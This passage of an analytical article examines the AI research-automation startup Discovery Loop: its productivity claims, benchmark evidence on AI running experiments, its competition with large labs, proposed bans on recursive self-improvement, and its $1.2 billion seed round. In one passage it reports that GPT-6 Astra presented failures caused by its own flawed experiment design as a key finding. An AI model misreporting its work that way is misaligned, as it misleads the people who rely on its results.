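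Radical, one of the two lead investors, describes more automation than the company does. Jacobs and Rosenberg describe thousands of parallel experiments "all without human intervention", but Dean did not say in his December post that the experiments run without people. Radical's profile of the company adds that the AI "iterates recursively", which may only mean that the loop repeats. Dean's summary was that the team is "starting to close the loop", which implies that people still do part of the work.

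Whether AI progress can sustain itself could depend on how much of the research people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research and found that progress could sustain itself under most of the model's plausible settings if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, this held only in the more favourable half of the settings, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

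### Five thousand loops and a factor of ten

Dean has published two figures about Discovery Loop's progress. The first is that it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. That averages about 42 a day over the 119 days between the launch and the announcement, and the total is about 116 for each of the 43 staff.

He did not define a loop, which could be a single experiment that takes one chip an hour or a long series of them. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use in their accounts, 5,000 one-hour experiments on one chip would cost $12,500. If each loop were as long as a full attempt at the TasteVal benchmark, which allows 40 hours on one chip, the total would be $500,000, or 0.04% of the seed round. A count of 5,000 is also unremarkable for the field. The best tenth of the attempts in TasteVal, which has two authors, contained about 1,600 experiments, so the whole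 project probably involved more than 5,000.

A count of attempts also leaves out how many succeeded. Suppose each loop tests one change, 50 of the 5,000 changes really help, and the test catches all of them. The other 4,950 do nothing, but chance makes 5% of them look helpful:

4,950 × 5% ≈ 248 false improvements

The team would then see 298 apparent improvements, of which only 50, or about one in six, would be real. Those 50 could still be valuable. If each made training 1% more efficient and the effects multiplied, efficiency would rise by about 64%. To judge the figure, an outsider would need to know what counts as a loop, what share of loops produced a gain that survived a repeat test, and how large the gains were compared with what human researchers would have achieved with the same compute.

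The second figure is that the team is "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere", based on "various metrics". Dean doesn't name the metrics or the other places. The choice of metric could account for the entire tenfold difference. For example, if an engineer at a large company runs four experiments a week and one at Discovery Loop runs 40, but each learns only one useful thing, the Discovery Loop engineer is ten times as productive when measured by experiments run and no more productive when measured by useful findings.

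Even with a good metric, output per person could rise for reasons other than automation. The company chose its staff from thousands of applicants, gives them a great deal of compute, and has no customers' systems to maintain. Any of these would raise output per person without automation. Isolating automation's effect would require comparing similar engineers working on the same problems with the same compute, some with the automated loop and some without. Dean has published nothing like this, so neither figure is evidence that research automation works. The founders' records support the narrower claim that the infrastructure is likely to be good.

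### Where AI already beats experts

TasteVal compares people and AI models under the same conditions, a kind of comparison that the company's figures lack. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight machine-learning tasks, including choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experienced researchers, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard to beat. Human and AI participants described their experiments in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. This held programming skill constant, so the test measures how well participants choose and interpret experiments.

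The main measure is a ratio of compute. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its average covers only seven, but scoring the experts on the same seven barely changes it. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

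This is strong evidence that AI can run part of the loop well. The comparison also favored the humans, because it compared the model's average over six attempts per task with the best human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Yet the quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are improving much faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at reaching a better one, which may matter more to a company that sells discoveries.

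Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 final entries for new ideas, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger entries combined known methods. The human entries contained no inventions either, so the 40-hour limit may explain the lack of new ideas as much as the limits of AI do.

In a further test on four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and the practice data, so models had to invent their own way to measure progress, as scientists usually do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but a drop is what one would expect if models depend on a clear score.

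TasteVal's tasks also specified the problem to work on, and choosing a problem may be harder. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which research proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs. Other researchers would agree with their choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Where AI still falls short

Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. In the October 2026 run, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work has to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

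Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that once again none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

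The complete failure is partly because Epoch tends to drop tasks that AI can already do. For example, once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart in one try, Epoch removed that task from the test and gave part of the work to AI.

TasteVal and the Epoch test can both be right because they ask for different things. TasteVal compares how quickly a model and an expert reach the same number. Epoch asks whether a whole piece of work is good enough to use, and a single serious mistake can mean it isn't. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time:

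0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

Such a model could still be faster than any employee on most of the ten. Mollick (2026) calls this kind of ability "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, because a model can perform like an expert at one part of a task and do much worse than people at another.

Both tests found the same weakness in the learning step. In TasteVal, the strongest human competitors first measured how much their scores varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment that gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A loop that makes such a mistake in its tenth experiment can base the next thousand on it.

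Practice alone may not fix this. In a test described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems played the complex game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. The test dates from July, and newer models may do better. In TasteVal, recent models were already more likely than older ones to keep improving late in an attempt. Discovery Loop could also store its results in a database or retrain its models on them, instead of relying on what an agent remembers.

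The evidence favours the company's starting point, because Discovery Loop's agents work on machine-learning experiments with a clear score, which is where AI performs best. There is much less support for the hope that the same loop will soon choose important questions in medicine or energy and answer them without supervision.

### What a small lab could gain against the giants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already automate part of their own research, and they have far more compute than Discovery Loop. The startup needs an advantage they cannot easily copy.

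Discovery Loop's most likely advantage over a large lab is that it can start from scratch. The team built its own infrastructure within days of the launch, which gives it full control over how, when and where its experiments run. A large lab can't replace its systems in a week, because thousands of employees and many millions of customers depend on them. It must also divide its chips between research and paying users, while Discovery Loop can use nearly all of its compute for experiments. A young company can also try unusual methods that a large lab would hesitate to try, because a failure would not delay a flagship product.

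Independence might also help Discovery Loop attract customers, because a chemical company may not want to show its research problems to a lab that plans to enter its market. Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop and the two companies' joint research could weaken that appeal.

The counterargument is that rivals can build the same loop. Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* points out that Google has used AlphaEvolve, its AI system for finding better algorithms, to improve its data centres, chip designs and model training. Google can test an idea in its own systems and then use it directly in the next generation of its chips and models. Discovery Loop's founders know how well this works because they spent much of their careers improving Google's infrastructure.

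Another difficulty is that an improvement that helps a small model may not help one a thousand times larger, and only a lab with enough chips can check. TasteVal describes its tasks, which need one chip, as far below the scale of leading AI development. A tenfold advantage in productivity would also not be enough on its own to close the gap with the large labs. If Dean's figure is right, 43 people would do the work of 430, but each large lab employs thousands.

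A deeper problem is that successful automation could reduce the value of Discovery Loop's main asset, the exceptional research talent of its four founders. Anyone would be able to rent good experimental judgement, which an Anthropic model already supplies in TasteVal for less than $300 per attempt. Once every lab has capable automated researchers, the lab with the most chips can run the most of them, so the compute that Discovery Loop's rivals own could become more valuable.

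The founders would probably answer that somebody still has to design the loop, decide what it should work on and notice when it goes wrong, and the Epoch results suggest that this will remain true for a while. Discovery Loop may also succeed without overtaking anyone, by selling a system for running experiments to companies that have none. But it has not said whether its agents run on its own models or a rival's, and depending on a rival's models would leave it in a weaker position than building its own.

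### Proposed limits on AI that improves AI

Some people want to slow or stop this kind of work because AI that speeds up its own development could leave too little time to find and correct faults. In late November 2026, Anthropic proposed a waiting period for AI that improves AI. The waiting period does not bind Discovery Loop, because Anthropic has no authority over other companies. It could become binding if Discovery Loop adopted it, a legislature made it law, or Anthropic wrote it into its contracts with companies that use its models.

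Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason magazine reported in November. It would be narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September and which has not become law. As an American company, Discovery Loop would have to obey either ban if it passed.

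A ban on recursive self-improvement might cover the company's present work, depending on how the law defined the term. A law against any AI system that improves AI models would probably cover it, since Dean says that agents are working on the company's models. A law that applied only to systems above a certain level of ability, or only to loops without human approval, might not. A broad ban would also apply to the field the company chose to automate first. Discovery Loop could still run automated experiments in chemistry or engineering, but it could no longer improve the agents running them in the same way.

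## What the round shows about investors' appetite

Discovery Loop closed its $1.2 billion round in a year when members of Congress proposed banning part of its work. It would be easy to conclude that investors want research-automation startups badly enough to accept that risk. Getting from the sum to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The sum reflects the returns that investors expect.
2. The money followed the idea and not the founders.
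3. These investors stand for the market.
4. The sum is unusual for its time.

The inference fails if any one of them is false. Someone who is 70% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 24% sure that all four hold:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

### Expected returns and other motives

Khosla Ventures, one of the two lead investors, agreed to the deal partly because Jeff Dean was the one asking. Two days after the launch, Samir Kaul, a general partner at Khosla, discussed the decision on the technology talk show TBPN, in the episode *AI Viruses, OpenAI's First Device, WSJ Mansion Section* (2026). He called it "one of those dreams when someone like Jeff calls you" and said Dean could have picked any venture firm. Radical, the other lead investor, had seen the founders' slides, but Kaul said he had not.

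Investors appear to have feared that if they hesitated, a rival firm would own a stake in the next Google. An investor who is grateful for a place in the round is unlikely to bargain hard, so the price may partly reflect competition for access to Dean.

Kaul argued that an investor can lose its money only once, while a company like OpenAI can return a thousand times the investment. He considers a failure rate of 60% or 70% normal and thinks a firm that fails less often is taking too little risk. Khosla also put only "a portion of our fund" into Discovery Loop.

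To see why the portion matters, suppose a firm with a $5 billion fund puts $250 million, or 5%, into Discovery Loop at the reported $10 billion pre-money valuation, and the rest of the fund triples in value. As in the earlier calculation of what a backer has to believe, assume the company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $672 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, and that later rounds halve the firm's stake.

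| Case | Chance | From Discovery Loop | From everything else | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm invests and the company fails | 90% | Nothing | $14.25 billion | 2.85 times the money |
| The firm invests and the company succeeds | 10% | $7.5 billion | $14.25 billion | 4.35 times the money |
| The firm does not invest | – | – | $15 billion | 3 times the money |

The fund triples on average whether or not it makes the investment. A failure would barely hurt its record, while a success would make it one of the best large funds of its generation. A manager who cares only about returns can therefore sensibly invest $250 million in a company that will probably fail. The small share of the fund at risk is consistent with the premise about returns, but it is not evidence that the leads thought success was likely.

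The seed investment also buys a chance to invest more later. Investors often have a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough new shares in each later round to keep their percentage of the company. Kaul dislikes using it by default. He wants his partners to argue for investing about three times the pro rata amount or about a third of it, and compares this to changing a Super Bowl bet at half-time. If Khosla follows that rule at Discovery Loop's next round, the amount it invests will be better evidence of its opinion of the technology than the seed round is, because by then it will have seen results.

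Alphabet's motives are more mixed, since it is also Discovery Loop's supplier and research partner and had reason to stay close to the founders. On launch day, Google announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up the top job at Google DeepMind, and Fortune reports that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news. For a company worth trillions of dollars, that is at least $100 billion, more than 80 times the whole seed round. Shareholders were reacting to several things at once, so the fall doesn't measure what the four founders were worth to Google. But a stake in their company is small next to sums like these, so Alphabet could treat it as insurance and care little about the return.

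Some of the individual investors, including scientists, may have been supporting a mission or a friend as much as seeking a profit. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, according to Fortune.

Radical and Khosla negotiated the price, though, and Alphabet and the individuals mostly accepted it. The premise about returns therefore holds reasonably well for the investors who most influenced the valuation. It is less certain for the total raised, because nobody outside the deal knows how much of the $1.2 billion came from Alphabet.

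### The reasons the lead investors gave

Jacobs and Rosenberg begin Radical's announcement with the idea behind Discovery Loop. They write that their firm started from the belief that AI will speed up science and engineering, and that the scientific method is slow because people run experiments by hand, one after another. They spend three paragraphs on this and about six on the founders. In the newsletter by Jacobs and Dean, Jacobs called the founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever".

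Kaul also gave both kinds of reason, and his case for the idea is an analogy with coding. He argued that startups such as Cognition and Factory do well because an AI system that writes a program can test almost at once whether it works. He expects Dean's team to look for the same quick feedback in research. Investors already value coding startups highly. *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, may raise money at a valuation of up to $80 billion, compared with $48 billion in September. But Cognition has a product on the market, so its valuation is only indirect evidence of what investors would pay for research automation.

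Kaul also said that Khosla had passed on "virtually all" of the other new AI labs, although he described their founders as superstars. He thought talent alone did not justify the prices, and he could not see how those labs would stay ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders' fame was therefore not enough to persuade Khosla to invest.

This is the best evidence that the idea mattered, but it is not conclusive. Discovery Loop had different founders as well as a different plan from the labs that Khosla rejected, and Kaul called Dean's group a one-of-a-kind team. He also committed his firm's money without looking at the founders' slides laying out the plan. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, the hedge-fund site's report on the deal, takes the opposite view from Kaul's and describes the round as "priced on the pedigree".

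Investors' public statements are weak evidence of their appetite. They write them to please the founders and attract the next one, and they risk no money by praising someone. The amounts other companies raised are a better guide.

### Research automation under other founders

Several companies have an aim close to Discovery Loop's but founders with different reputations.

Lila Sciences came out of Flagship Pioneering, the firm that created the vaccine maker Moderna. It combines AI with robotic laboratories and was better known for its biotechnology backers than for AI celebrities. It announced a $200 million seed round in March 2025 and had raised a $350 million Series A by that October.

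Periodic Labs, which wants AI to discover new materials by running physical experiments, raised a $300 million seed round in September 2025. Its co-founder Liam Fedus came from OpenAI, and *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (Sina, 2026) calls him a co-creator of ChatGPT in its headline.

Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design startup, followed its $35 million seed round with a $300 million Series A. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips.

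Recursive Superintelligence is the closest match to Discovery Loop, since its AI also runs the research loop. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, sold an earlier AI company to Salesforce, and another of its eight founders, Yuandong Tian, was a research director at Meta. Early reports put its funding at $500 million or more, at a $4 billion pre-money valuation. The company announced $650 million in May 2026.

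Two researchers from Anthropic, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, founded Mirendil. Within a single quarter, the company went from a $1 billion valuation to discussing one of $5 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about startups working on self-improving AI. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* that CuspAI, a materials startup outside this group, was seeking $400 million in June 2026. Investors are clearly willing to fund AI for science led by people other than Jeff Dean. It is less clear whether they pay more for AI for science than for other aims when the founders are about equally well known.

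The table sorts the first large rounds by both. It leaves out Mirendil, whose billion came later.

| | Research automation | Another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known founders | Discovery Loop, $1.2 billion | Thinking Machines Lab, $2 billion; Ineffable Intelligence, $1.1 billion; AMI Labs, $1.03 billion; Safe Superintelligence, $1 billion |
| Founders known mainly to specialists | Recursive Superintelligence, $650 million; Periodic Labs, $300 million; Lila Sciences, $200 million; Ricursive Intelligence, $35 million | River AI, $1.1 billion; humans&, $480 million; Flapping Airplanes, $180 million |

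Every lab with widely known founders raised at least $1 billion, whatever it planned to build. River AI was the only other lab to raise that much, and it already had a paid product. On these figures, the founders' fame predicts the size of a first round much better than the lab's aim does.

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, also allows a closer comparison. It wants to train large AI models on less data and keep chips from sitting idle. It has no product, no revenue and about two dozen employees. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it still raised $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation, four times its valuation in January. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the round. Kleiner Perkins and Alphabet's venture arm GV took part, so two of Discovery Loop's backers, or firms closely related to them, also funded a quite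 different idea.

Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes are fairly comparable. Both are young labs whose founders are far less famous than Dean, and they raised the same sum within weeks of each other, but only Mirendil is trying to automate research. If investors were paying extra for that aim, Mirendil should have had the higher valuation, but the one discussed in its talks was slightly lower.

### Why these cases cannot settle it

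In an ideal experiment, Dean would pitch a company that automates research to one group of investors and a different company, such as one building a coding assistant, to another group. The real cases are much less controlled.

The table has very few companies, and Discovery Loop is the only one in its cell, so moving a single company can change the pattern. Sina's headline is a reason to count Fedus, of Periodic Labs, as widely known. If Periodic Labs moves up a row, famous founders with this aim have raised anything from $300 million to $1.2 billion, and fame would look less decisive.

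Periodic also raised its money 14 months before Discovery Loop announced its round, and AI labs' valuations rose a great deal in between. Some of what investors seem to have paid for Dean's name may therefore reflect the higher valuations of 2026.

Founders also choose their ideas. Huxiu observes that the people starting self-improvement companies abroad come overwhelmingly from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the best-known researchers think automating research is the most promising thing to do, they will tend to pitch that idea, and comparing funded companies cannot show whether the founders' fame or the idea attracted investors. Data on companies that failed to raise money for the same idea would help, but they rarely announce the failure.

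Huxiu's Chinese examples are the closest test of whether investors would back the idea without a famous founder. 超衍智能 (Chaoyan Zhineng), founded in June 2026 by an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, raised almost 400 million yuan ($50 million to $60 million) in three months. That is a lot for such a young company, but about a twentieth of what Discovery Loop raised. Chinese startups generally raise less than American ones, so the gap isn't all due to Dean. Some of the money also came from public funds, which may invest more to strengthen China's position in AI than to make a profit.

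The idea may also have affected the round by making the company expensive to run. Recursive Superintelligence has committed about $410 million, or 63% of its money, to a single contract with Amazon's cloud business, and calls this the smallest such deal it will sign. "It's less about headcount and more about agent count," Socher said, as quoted in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026). With about 25 employees, Recursive raised $26 million per person, close to Discovery Loop's $28 million. Perhaps the idea determines how much such a company asks for, and investors decide whether to agree based on the founders' reputations. That would explain the similar sums per person even if investors have no special enthusiasm for research automation.

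### Investors who stayed out

Six firms and about 200 individuals bought shares in Discovery Loop, and many of them have ties to one another. The round shows little about the appetite of the thousands of other investors in the market. No fund appears to have said publicly that it turned the company down. Funds seldom announce such decisions, since they gain nothing by it and may want to invest in the same founders later.

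Kaul, one of the round's lead investors, is also the sceptic who has said the most on the record. He declined most new labs and criticised the way other firms invest in them. He objects to "party rounds", in which many investors each buy a small piece of a very expensive company and none does much to help build it. "I'd be shorting that all day," he said of a fund that puts 50% or 60% of its money into such rounds.

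He also rejected the common argument that a failed lab will at least find a buyer. In the deals for the coding startup Windsurf and the data company Scale AI, he said, individuals did very well but investors received far less than the headline price. The show's hosts added that if a small lab makes a breakthrough, a large one can copy it within months and sell it to millions of customers, and Kaul agreed.

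Discovery Loop's round may not differ much from the ones Kaul criticises. He likes to own 20% of a company, and his favourite example is Rocket Lab, where about $5 million bought Khosla a third of the business. At the reported $10 billion valuation, all of Discovery Loop's new investors together own about 11%, so Khosla's share must be smaller. Kaul would probably reply that his firm co-led the round and kept most of its fund for cheaper companies. He called an investment in Dean "something you can't say no to", which makes it an exception to his strategy and therefore poor evidence of a general appetite for such rounds, even at Khosla.

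Private-market prices also don't reflect sceptics' opinions. Anyone who thinks a listed company is overpriced can sell its shares short, which pushes the price down, but nobody can short a startup. Suppose 100 venture firms study a lab, and 90 think it is worth $3 billion while ten think it is worth $12 billion. The ten can fund the whole round at $10 billion, and could even oversubscribe it, while the other 90 have no effect on the price.

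Investors' resistance is easier to see in later rounds. Thinking Machines Lab failed to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and by early December nobody had confirmed the round that Discovery Loop was reportedly seeking at the same valuation. First rounds, by contrast, have tended to grow. Recursive raised $150 million more than the minimum in early reports, and Discovery Loop raised about $200 million more. Investors seem willing to accept valuations of $4 billion to $10 billion for a new lab with strong founders, but to hesitate at several times that.

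There is a good reply to the worry about representativeness, which is that the money for similar companies comes from many places. Huxiu finds Sequoia, Nvidia, AMD and Andreessen Horowitz among the backers of self-improvement startups, along with a British government fund, and one Shanghai public fund has invested in three Chinese ones. Its partial count comes to more than $3 billion in six months. But three companies account for most of that:

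$1.1 billion + $1.0 billion + $0.65 billion = $2.75 billion

The three companies are Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop (counted at the sum reported before its round closed) and Recursive. Ineffable is mainly a bet on learning from trial and error, and leaving it out reduces the total by more than a third. So the field's backers are more varied than Discovery Loop's investor list suggests, but the field's size depends heavily on which companies are counted.

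### A billion dollars in 2026

A small number of huge deals now account for much of the early-stage money. In January 2026, more than 40% of all seed and Series A money went into rounds of $100 million or more, by Crunchbase's count. Discovery Loop's round is hundreds of times the size of a typical seed round, but this concentration makes the comparison misleading.

The rest of the market has grown as well. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, 54 times Discovery Loop's sum. In the week of Discovery Loop's launch, 25 notable deals totaled $6.3 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026). A $1.2 billion round would have equaled 19% of that total, which is large, but most of the week's funding would still have gone to other companies.

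Discovery Loop's round would have been the largest American round in August, when the largest was just over $1.1 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The 15 Largest US Funding Rounds of August 2026* (2026). It would not have been the largest in July, when one company raised $10 billion. Investors are also putting large sums into companies other than AI labs. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026), which seems to exclude American companies, lists only rounds of at least $300 million, including some raised by makers of small nuclear reactors, fusion machines and military drones.

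New research labs are the fairest comparison. Rojas cites a June 2026 analysis in which more than 40 of them had raised over $40 billion since 2024, or about $1 billion each. A narrower count gives 29 labs and $23 billion, or about $800 million each. A few labs with very large totals pull both averages up. Still, Discovery Loop's single round was only somewhat larger than the average lab's total funding. Fewer than 35% of the labs studied had anything to sell.

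Similar deals also kept arriving while Discovery Loop's round was open. In September, the British startup Emulate was in talks to raise up to $700 million in a seed round, a month after three former Google DeepMind researchers founded it. They had worked on world models, including Genie 3, which turns a written description into an interactive 3D scene. The terms were not final, and Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, cites two pre-money valuations, $3.7 billion from the Financial Times and $3 billion from Bloomberg. The full $700 million would buy about 16% of the company at the higher valuation and 19% at the lower. Lightspeed, which also backed Discovery Loop and Ineffable, was expected to be one of the lead investors. The three companies have different aims, but all their founders came from Google.

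In October, Physical Intelligence, which builds AI for robots, was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

| Company | Month in 2026 | New money | Valuation | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate | September | Up to $700 million | $3 billion or $3.7 billion pre-money | In talks |
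| Flapping Airplanes | October | $1 billion | $6 billion | Raised |
| Physical Intelligence | October | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | In talks |
| Mirendil | November | $1 billion | $5 billion in earlier talks | Raised |
| Discovery Loop | December | $1.2 billion | About $10 billion in August talks | Closed |

The size of Discovery Loop's round barely stands out in this group. Only two of the five companies set out to automate research, so the premise that the sum is unusual for its time is the weakest of the four. An investor who only wanted a stake in AI labs in 2026 would have seen requests for a billion dollars almost every month.

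The reported price is harder to explain by the general boom. At $10 billion pre-money, Discovery Loop's valuation would be roughly three times Emulate's and well above that of Flapping Airplanes, which was already on its second round. The only other lab in this comparison to reach $10 billion before taking its first outside money was Thinking Machines, which had a famous founder and a different plan. This suggests the founders were the main reason for the higher price, if the August figure, which Discovery Loop has never confirmed, is close to what investors paid.
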